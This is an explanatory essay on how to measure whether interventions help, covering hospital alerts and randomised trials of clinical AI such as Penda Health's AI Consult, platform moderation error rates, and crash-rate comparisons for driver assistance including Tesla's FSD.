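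Evidence that more alerts cause more fatigue is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them only once. Busy wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses. Asking staff about fatigue can also mislead. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

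### Posts removed by mistake

Platforms can identify needless interventions more easily than hospitals can, because treatment changes the patient while removing a post leaves its text intact. A second reviewer can check a stored copy of the post against the same rule, so a platform can estimate its precision by rechecking a random sample of removals.

A removal can be needless without being mistaken. If a moderator removes a hateful post that nobody would have read, the removal follows the rules but prevents nothing. It would be missed by rechecking, which finds only removals that the rules did not justify.

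In January 2025 Meta said it had removed millions of items a day in the previous month, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. It later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. But a company that removes half as many posts will halve its mistakes even if its judgment is no better. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative. Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. These figures are near the better end of the range Meta gave in January, but still allow for many mistakes at its scale.

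The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Act itself does not specify how to calculate them, and different methods can give very different results. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. Users appeal 30 of the mistaken removals, and the platform restores 24 of those posts. Users also appeal 85 correct removals and lose.

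| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that were mistakes | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 24 of 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 24 of 115 | 21% |

The share of removals reversed is far below the true error rate because an error counts only if the author notices the removal, bothers to appeal and persuades the platform. Many authors won't appeal over a joke that was a day old. A platform could lower this figure further by making appeals harder or rejecting more of them. The share of appeals that succeed is closer to the true error rate in this example, but it depends on who appeals. If twice as many people whose posts broke the rules appealed and lost, it would fall to 12% with no change in the platform's accuracy.

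### Expert review, silent mode and replay

When records don't show whether an intervention was needed, a hospital can ask experts what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such judgments for patients who remained unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of 2,497 patients, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal complication had occurred, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. For each patient, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated the chance of recovery.

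Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the truth, because nobody can check them and the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who ended treatment. The estimates still showed a difference between two models that the usual test had missed. Both models had an AUROC of about 0.88 for patients with known outcomes. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, one model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points and the other's by only 5. But the model that agreed with the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes, so agreement with experts is not a safe substitute for accuracy.

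Reviewers also need *blinding*, which means hiding information that could sway them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged 300 overrides without knowing how often each prescriber overrode alerts. Someone judging whether an alert was needless should also not see what happened after it, or every alert for a patient who stayed well will look like a false alarm. The study's reviewers had an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. High agreement shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but they could still all be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

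Two of the evaluations of Epic's sepsis model used silent mode. This avoids the guesswork about untreated patients, because predictions that nobody sees can't change the outcomes. If the invented hospital had run its system silently, it would have found the correct 120 in 600 and 120 in 200 directly. Staff would still have treated some patients on their own initiative, but that is part of the usual care the hospital wants to compare the system with.

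A silent run also tests whether the software works with live data. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally had AUROCs several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records. One possible reason is that some information in the records was not yet available when the models had to make their predictions.

But silent mode cannot show whether acting on the alerts helps, because nobody acts on them. Its results also go out of date once the system is live. If a hospital silently tests a new version while staff still receive alerts from the old one, the new version's correct warnings will look like false alarms whenever the old alerts lead staff to prevent the harm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide differences in how researchers describe and report them.

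Hiding an AI system's output protects patients from bad advice, and *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives this as a reason for initially hiding the findings from radiologists. But hiding the output also withholds good advice. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent use complicates informed consent, since the software may produce a warning that staff could have acted on.

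*Replay* means running a system on recorded cases. It works well for checking whether a car had any reason to brake, because engineers can run new software on old sensor data and check the video for an obstacle. It works less well for showing whether a crash would have followed, because if the new software brakes where the old software did not, the rest of the recording no longer shows how the other drivers would have reacted.

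For hospital records, *AI as an intervention* recommends a statistical form of replay called *off-policy evaluation*, which uses the results of past decisions to estimate how a different way of deciding would have worked. The records must include both treated and untreated patients who were otherwise similar, along with everything that influenced whom staff chose to treat. If staff treated every flagged patient, no statistical method can make up for the lack of untreated patients to compare them with. The hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random to create a comparison group.

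## Withholding the intervention at random

Suppose the invented hospital randomly splits its 600 flagged patients into two groups of 300. The software shows staff the alerts for one group and hides them for the other. Nobody can tell which patients are preventable, hopeless, backlash or safe, but because the split is random, both groups contain the same mix on average.

| Response type | Patients in each half | Deteriorate if staff see the alert | Deteriorate if the alert is hidden |
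|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hopeless | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Backlash | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 300 | 50 | 60 |

The difference between 60 and 50 deteriorations in 300 patients is 3.3 percentage points. Across all 600 flagged patients, that comes to 20 fewer deteriorations, a figure the hospital could not get from its own records. The random draw also balances factors nobody recorded, such as how worried a nurse was.

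The hospital still can't separate the 30 saves from the 10 harms the system caused. A real random draw would also rarely split the patients this evenly. With 300 patients in each group, chance could easily move the difference by 6 percentage points in either direction, so a trial of this size could make a helpful system look harmful.

### What to randomise, withhold and count

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned individual patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system to have their alerts shown or hidden. Many clinicians look after each inpatient there, and they change during the stay, so randomizing by clinician would have left many patients with some clinicians who saw alerts and some who didn't. The drawback of randomizing by patient is that clinicians may apply what they learn from one patient's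 alert to a later patient whose alert the software hides.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized clinicians rather than patients. Their tool comments on a clinician's notes during the visit, and a clinician who used it for one patient couldn't realistically forget what they had learned from it when treating the next.

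In a Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, chance decided when each of 45 wards would start. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes nine groups of five wards, which switched over one group at a time, every two months. This *stepped-wedge* design suits an alert that needs training for a whole team, and no ward goes without it for good. But most of the data with the alert come from late in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. (Hospitals that stagger an introduction without drawing lots have further problems.)

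In both the Yale and Saudi trials, the software kept recording silent alerts for the control group, so the researchers knew which control patients would have set one off. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation* describes a trial, now enrolling about 3,000 intensive-care patients, that compares "revealed" with "unrevealed" AI alerts. A clinician screens the alerts and contacts the treating team about the relevant ones. The trial will therefore measure the value of an alert plus a colleague's call, which may be quite different from the value of a pop-up.

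A hospital that doesn't want to hide an alert completely could delay it. A two-hour delay would show the benefit of two extra hours of warning, but not of the whole system.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. Deaths are hard to miscount, but they are rare. Trials of more common outcomes need fewer patients, but they can mislead if the intervention changes how often staff check for those outcomes, because extra tests can find more deterioration in patients who are no sicker. In the Yale trial, staff repeated the creatinine blood test used to define kidney injury in 87.2% of patients with an alert and 85.2% of the others.

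### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of the patients. AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o during both studies below, checks their notes in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert but must acknowledge a red one before going on.

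In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, and she said he "would have just gone home" if a yellow box had not appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect and started him on medication.

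This is better evidence than most such stories, because Njeri had already settled on another diagnosis when the alert came. The alert very probably led to the correct diagnosis sooner. It is less certain that it prevented any harm, since another clinician might have heard the same sound a month later. The story also can't show how many heart defects AI Consult missed, or how many healthy babies it sent to specialists.

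Njeri's colleagues liked the tool too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, surveyed clinicians who had it. Every respondent said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". But these clinicians hadn't seen how the same patients would have fared without the tool.

The same study compared visits to clinicians who had AI Consult with visits to clinicians who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. If there were enough calls, I would trust them more than the notes.

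Notes are an awkward measure for a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't write it down looks worse in the notes than one whom the software reminded to do so.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with AI Consult and 51 without it. Patients did not know which group they were in, and neither did the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days later. Kenyan family doctors, also unaware of the group, decided which patients had a *treatment failure*, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

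The notes were again better with AI Consult. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition, although some of these groups were small.

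Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds ratio divides the odds of failure with AI Consult by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the AI. The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favours the control group.

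### Why adjustment reversed the result

The draw covered only 103 clinicians at 16 clinics, and it left some clinics very lopsided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw comparison partly compares clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

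| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic.

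Something like this probably happened at Penda. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis and is the better estimate. Still, a result that changes direction under adjustment depends heavily on the model, so readers should see both versions. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio (1 − 0.77) and doesn't show that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

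### "No significant difference"

The interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. It also includes reductions of a quarter or more, which would be well worth four cents a patient. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

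Their summary that AI Consult "did not reduce treatment failure" is therefore too strong. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. Their statement that the tool was safe is also too strong. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, and the researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

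The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 716. Clinicians apparently often didn't use good advice, so the trial's results may reflect how they used AI Consult more than how good its advice was.

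A review of red alerts would miss the serious problems that AI Consult marked yellow or green. It would have missed Njeri's patient, whose alert was yellow. The review also can't show how often the clinician would have done the right thing anyway. To find out, reviewers could run the software on the control group's stored notes and count how many of the flagged problems the clinicians had already dealt with.

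### Alerts for kidney injury, heart risk and sepsis

The Yale alert used a fixed rule about creatinine rather than a trained model, but evaluators face the same problem with either. Among 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with an alert died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without one. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13.

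Results were much worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without (8.6%). At the control group's rate, the alert group would have had about 27 fewer deaths. Deaths were slightly less common with alerts at the four teaching hospitals, so the difference didn't show in the overall death rate, which was 8.9% in both groups.

The higher death rate may have been due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had decided to compare hospitals before alerts began at these two, but they chose to group them by teaching status only afterwards. Adjusting for differences between patients also lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. But the death rate at these hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, so the control group's rate was not unusually low. The researchers looked for a mechanism and found none. Patients with alerts did get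 more intravenous fluid, the treatment that worried the nurse in Henderson, but this did not explain the deaths. The researchers regard the harm as a hypothesis that needs testing, which seems right.

Alerts for kidney injury looked better in studies without random assignment. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. Hospitals often improve several things at once, so in a before-and-after comparison the effects of other improvements can be mistaken for effects of the alert. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often. Wilson told Medical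 Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that "most wouldn't systematically test these things".

A Taiwanese trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 patients had a more encouraging result. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a trained model read patients' ECGs and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the warnings caused it. Those patients also received more intensive care.

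The Saudi trial has the same puzzle as Penda's. Its alert went to a patient's nurse and doctor when at least two of three simple warning signs were present, according to NEJM Clinician. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* reports that, before adjustment, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, against 3.1% of 30,613 on wards without it. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), a statistically significant benefit.

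This time the groups differed in timing. Most control patients came in 2019 and early 2020, and most patients with active alerts came later, when some wards had switched to treating COVID-19. Adjustment was unavoidable, but the whole benefit depends on how well it accounts for the pandemic.

Sensible Medicine dismisses the benefit as one life per 1,000 patients. That figure comes from the raw difference of 0.1 percentage points, but that difference reflects higher mortality with the alert. If the adjusted result is right, the benefit is closer to one life per 200 patients. The article's other criticisms are stronger. The trial did not count deaths after discharge, and patients on wards with the alert had more emergency calls, more new dialysis and more *C. difficile* bowel infections, which are often linked to antibiotics.

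| Trial | Outcome | With alert | Without alert | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Kidney-injury alert, Yale | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% | Relative risk 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| ECG alert, Taiwan | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
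| Sepsis alert, Saudi Arabia | Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |

### How many patients a trial needs

In the invented hospital, the system lowers deteriorations among all patients from 2.0% to 1.8%. The usual formula for the number of patients a trial needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.0373 / 0.000004, or about 73,000 patients per group and 146,000 in total. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300 per group. Small effects require far more patients because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

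Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the AI Consult trial, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. NPR does not say how large a difference he meant, but by this formula 139,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.8%.

Penda would have needed more clinicians as well as more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. Trial planners account for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar those patients' outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. On that assumption, a group of 50 clinicians can't provide more information than 50/0.0056, or about 8,900, independent patients, however many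 people they see. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take more than 400 clinicians in each group.

Silent alerts can make a trial smaller. If the invented hospital compares only flagged patients, it needs about 2,100 per group to detect a fall from 20% to 16.7%. It flags 6 of every 100 patients, so the trial would need about 70,000 patients in total instead of 146,000. This reduction depends on each alert having no effect on other patients, which may not be true on a busy ward.

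By the same formula, detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% with 80% power takes about 12,000 patients per group, but the Taiwanese trial had about 16,000 in total. When a trial is small for the effect it is measuring, significant results tend to overestimate that effect, so the true benefit may well be smaller than reported.

### When the experiment changes behaviour

Control groups often get some of the intervention by accident, which researchers call *contamination*. At Penda, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, and clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings. Some may also have learned from the tool before the trial, since Penda had introduced an earlier version in February 2024. Korom and colleagues found this kind of learning in the AI group, where the share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35%.

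Contamination usually makes an effect look smaller. Suppose the invented hospital's control group gets a fifth of the benefit, so its deterioration rate is 1.96% instead of 2.0%. The trial would then need about 113,000 patients per group instead of 73,000, and would still underestimate the benefit. Wilson and colleagues enrolled 20% more patients to allow for contamination, but noted that a larger sample does not remove the bias.

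General-purpose chatbots make it harder to keep a control group free of AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. The experts described control participants who could easily get AI elsewhere, and models that changed during a study. Whether a control clinician's use of a chatbot counts as contamination depends on what the trial is meant to find out. If clinicians everywhere use chatbots, then chatbots are part of usual care, and a trial that banned them from the control group would measure the benefit over a kind of care that no longer exists.

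An experiment can also change how people respond to the alerts they see. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models this for judges who receive risk scores. In one of its models, people pay more attention to advice when they get it more regularly. Suppose a clinician would treat an extra 10% of patients if she followed every alert. She follows 50% of alerts when she gets them for half her patients, but 80% when she gets them for all. A trial that randomly assigns alerts to half her patients would measure an increase of 5 points, although giving her alerts for every patient would produce an increase of 8.

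The bias can also go the other way. If clinicians have limited time and respond less as alerts pile up, a trial that hides half the alerts will overestimate the effect of showing them all. Raji and Liu suggest randomising decision-makers as well as cases, for example by giving one judge scores in every case and another none. This is closer to how an institution would use the system, but it brings back the problem of having too few clinicians.

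These are models, and their simulations assume the behaviour they set out to illustrate. But they show a limitation of a common check for whether one case affects another. An earlier bail experiment, in which a judge saw scores only in even-numbered cases, found no sign of this. Raji and Liu point out that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores the same, so it could not detect an effect of that share. The Yale trial has a similar limitation. The effect of its alerts did not change over time, but clinicians saw alerts for only about half of the eligible patients throughout.

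### Is it fair to withhold an alert?

Withholding an alert could let a patient die whom the alert would have saved. In the invented hospital's draw, 15 patients deteriorate because staff never saw their alerts. But 5 others deteriorate because staff did see their alerts, and before the trial nobody knows which number is larger. Patients in the control group also still get usual care.

The Yale trial shows that this uncertainty can be real. Its ethics boards judged that the alert posed minimal risk and waived consent, partly because telling control patients about their kidney injury would have spoiled the comparison. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that "the assumption of minimal risk proved incorrect". If the alerts contributed to the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, the patients there whose alerts the software hid were better off.

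That defence weakens as evidence of benefit grows. It would be hard to justify withholding an alert that good trials had already shown to save lives, but researchers could compare two versions of it instead. They also need to check for harm at particular hospitals, not only across the whole trial. An independent board reviewed the Yale trial four times, but its analyses did not separate the hospitals. Coons reports that for the follow-up research, Wilson's team planned an additional safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals, with an outside board deciding whether to continue.

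Wilson (2021), in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials*, finds it strange that a hospital may be able to use an alert without real oversight but not study it rigorously. A hospital that switches on an untested alert for everyone exposes more patients to its risks than a trial would, and learns less. The hospital's intention to help all its patients doesn't make the alert any safer, though it matters to many people that a trial deliberately leaves some out.

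Asking patients for consent is sometimes practical. At Penda, researchers asked before the consultation, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. Asking did not spoil the comparison, because it told patients nothing about their own diagnosis. Getting consent would be much harder with unconscious patients in intensive care.

Platforms can run very large experiments cheaply. In the Nextdoor trial, going without the filter did little harm to a typical reader, because offensive posts were so rare. But the trial randomised readers, so other members could still see the hidden posts, and the trial could not test whether hiding a post from everyone would discourage its author. Withholding moderation can also hurt people outside the experiment who never agreed to take part, such as the target of a threat. A platform can reduce that risk by randomising only borderline posts, but it would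 then learn little about the worst ones.

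## Comparing cars with and without driver assistance

Drivers choose whether to buy driver assistance and when to switch it on. Evaluators can therefore rarely compare randomly assigned groups, and have to compare the crash rates of cars with and without the system instead. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened, such as miles driven. The two groups can have very different crash rates even if the system has no effect on crashes.

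### How a useless system can look safe

Suppose a driver-assistance system has no effect on crashes. With or without it, drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 0.8 in towns. Drivers switch it on mostly on motorways.

| | Motorway miles | Town miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 18 + 8 = 26 | 0.26 |
| System off | 40 million | 60 million | 8 + 48 = 56 | 0.56 |

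The system shows no benefit when the evaluator compares motorway miles and town miles separately. It appears to prevent 54% of crashes when the evaluator combines them.

Real roads differ by a similar amount. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstate motorways carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about three times as many crashes per mile driven.

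Matching on road type is not enough if drivers also use assistance at easier moments on the same road. Koopman mentions reports that FSD, Tesla's supervised driving system, switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. If the driver takes over and crashes in the glare a minute later, the crash counts as a manual driving crash.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing cars that have a system, whether or not it was on, with cars that lack it, but this makes any effect look smaller. Cicchino cites a study of GM's Super Cruise in which 28% of the cars that had the system never used it. In the other cars, it was on for an average of 40% of the miles driven on roads where it works. If Super Cruise halved crashes while it was on, the equipped cars as a group would have only about 14% fewer crashes on those roads.

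Such a comparison also depends on who buys the system. People who pay extra for it may be more careful drivers, and their cars may be newer or have better headlights.

### Emergency braking and partial automation

The evidence is much stronger for automatic emergency braking, which acts only when the car predicts a collision, than for *partial automation*, which continuously steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Much of this evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), two insurer-funded American research organisations.

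IIHS (2024) and HLDI both studied the Nissan Rogue from model years 2017 to 2019. IIHS found that Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking ran into the car ahead 49% less often on motorways than Rogues without them. This is close to the 49% to 50% that Cicchino cites from US studies of several manufacturers' cars on all roads. Yet HLDI found that insurance claims for damage to other people's property were only 8% lower for Rogues with these systems.

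Both results can be right because they measure different things. Property claims include many car-park scrapes that emergency braking was not meant to prevent. If about one claim in six came from the kind of crash it is meant to prevent, halving those crashes would lower total claims by 8%.

HLDI's results for BMWs show how easily one feature can be credited with another's effect. Property-damage claims were 13% lower for BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The additional reduction could have come from the cruise control, from the better emergency braking that Cicchino found these BMWs also had, or from both. The better braking system used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. Cicchino could not separate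 the two effects and left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her own study.

A newer HLDI study covers Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 13% lower for cars with emergency braking alone and 39% lower for cars with the largest bundle of features. Claims for injuries to other people were 9% and 21% lower. The largest bundle had a more advanced version of emergency braking and added adaptive cruise control, lane departure prevention, automatic braking in reverse and other features. The 39% reduction is for the whole bundle, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one feature.

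Most of the features raised the average cost of a claim. Sensors are expensive to replace, and the features prevent many cheap, low-speed crashes, so the remaining crashes cost more on average. Someone who looked only at repair bills could conclude that the features had made crashes worse.

### Cicchino's negative control

HLDI found no extra benefit from partial automation on either the Nissans or the BMWs. But its claims data don't include the type of road, so minor crashes elsewhere, such as scrapes in car parks, could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Cicchino, who works at IIHS, looked for a motorway benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022.

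1. She estimated exposure from odometer readings, and adjusted for the car's model year and for the driver's state, age and sex.
2. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, such as running into the car ahead or drifting out of the lane on a motorway.
3. She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, with Rogues that had only the crash-avoidance features. The ProPILOT cars had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds.
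4. She repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. ProPILOT's lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another, and drivers seldom use such systems on local roads. Any real benefit should therefore have been much smaller there.

The last step is a *negative control*, a comparison in which the system should have little or no effect. A difference there points to some other cause.

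| Crashes of ProPILOT cars compared with cars that had only crash-avoidance features | On motorways | On roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the car ahead | 26% fewer (0–45%) | 43% fewer (20–59%) |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer (0–44%) | 31% fewer (7–49%) |

The apparent benefit was at least as large where the system was hardly used, so something else about these cars or their drivers was probably reducing their crashes.

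Headlights were one possible explanation for the difference. Rogues from these years had headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. Cicchino therefore analysed motorway crashes in the dark and in daylight separately. In the dark, cars with ProPILOT drifted out of their lane 43% less often than cars with only lane departure prevention. The difference was smaller in daylight.

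Headlights probably explain only part of the result. In other research, IIHS found that the better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, far less than 43%. They should also matter less for rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has its own lights. Cicchino does not know what explains the rest.

She acknowledges that her negative control also has a weakness. The odometer readings gave her each group's total miles, but not how many were on motorways. Suppose ProPILOT owners drive 50% of their miles on motorways and 20% on slow roads, while other owners drive 40% and 30%. Even if everyone drove equally safely, the ProPILOT cars would appear to have a third fewer crashes on slow roads and a quarter more on motorways. The study would understate any benefit of ProPILOT on motorways. So the control shows that the 26% is not good evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule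 one out.

The BMW result is also uncertain. BMWs with partial automation drifted out of their lane on motorways 11% less often than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the estimate ranges from 32% less often to 17% more often. All these systems are early versions, and newer ones may work better.

Even a very good driver-assistance system for motorways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of kinds such a system could prevent. If drivers used the system for half their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

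### Tesla's comparison with its own cars

FSD also works in towns, so it could prevent more kinds of crash. In the file supporting its bid for European approval, Tesla compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. The figures below are for North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

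| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Busier town roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

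The 61% is partly the illusion from the invented example, since drivers use FSD more on motorways. Applying the manual collision rate for each type of road to the miles driven there with FSD removes that part. At those rates, manual driving would have led to about 752 major collisions over the same miles. Tesla counted 382 with FSD, which is 49% fewer.

On its safety page, Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Its advantages are that both groups drive Teslas and that the same sensors record their collisions under the same definition.

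But the file also lists factors Tesla could not control for across the fleet: traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, and how complex the situation was. All of these could affect when a driver switches FSD on. Tesla therefore describes the results as "observational associations" and "not as causal estimates". Tesla is much less cautious on its safety page, where it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

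Whether such factors could explain the whole 49% depends on how selective drivers are about when they use FSD. Suppose the difficult miles on each type of road, such as those in fog or heavy traffic, bring five times as many crashes as the easy ones. If difficult miles made up 5% of FSD driving and 35% of manual driving, FSD would appear to halve the crash rate even if it prevented no crashes. Drivers would have to be very selective, so selectivity alone seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction, though other differences could add to its effect.

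The manually driven group seems to include many older cars. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, while the manual figures cover 25 billion miles in ten months, which matches the 30 billion miles a year that Tesla gives for its entire manually driven US fleet. The drivers may also differ, because Koopman points out that people who pay for FSD may be wealthier or more experienced and live in areas with better roads.

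Tesla could test for such differences with a negative control of its own. FSD can do little to stop another car from hitting a Tesla waiting at a red light. If Teslas using FSD also had half as many of these collisions per stop, the cause would have to be a difference in the drivers, the cars or the places.

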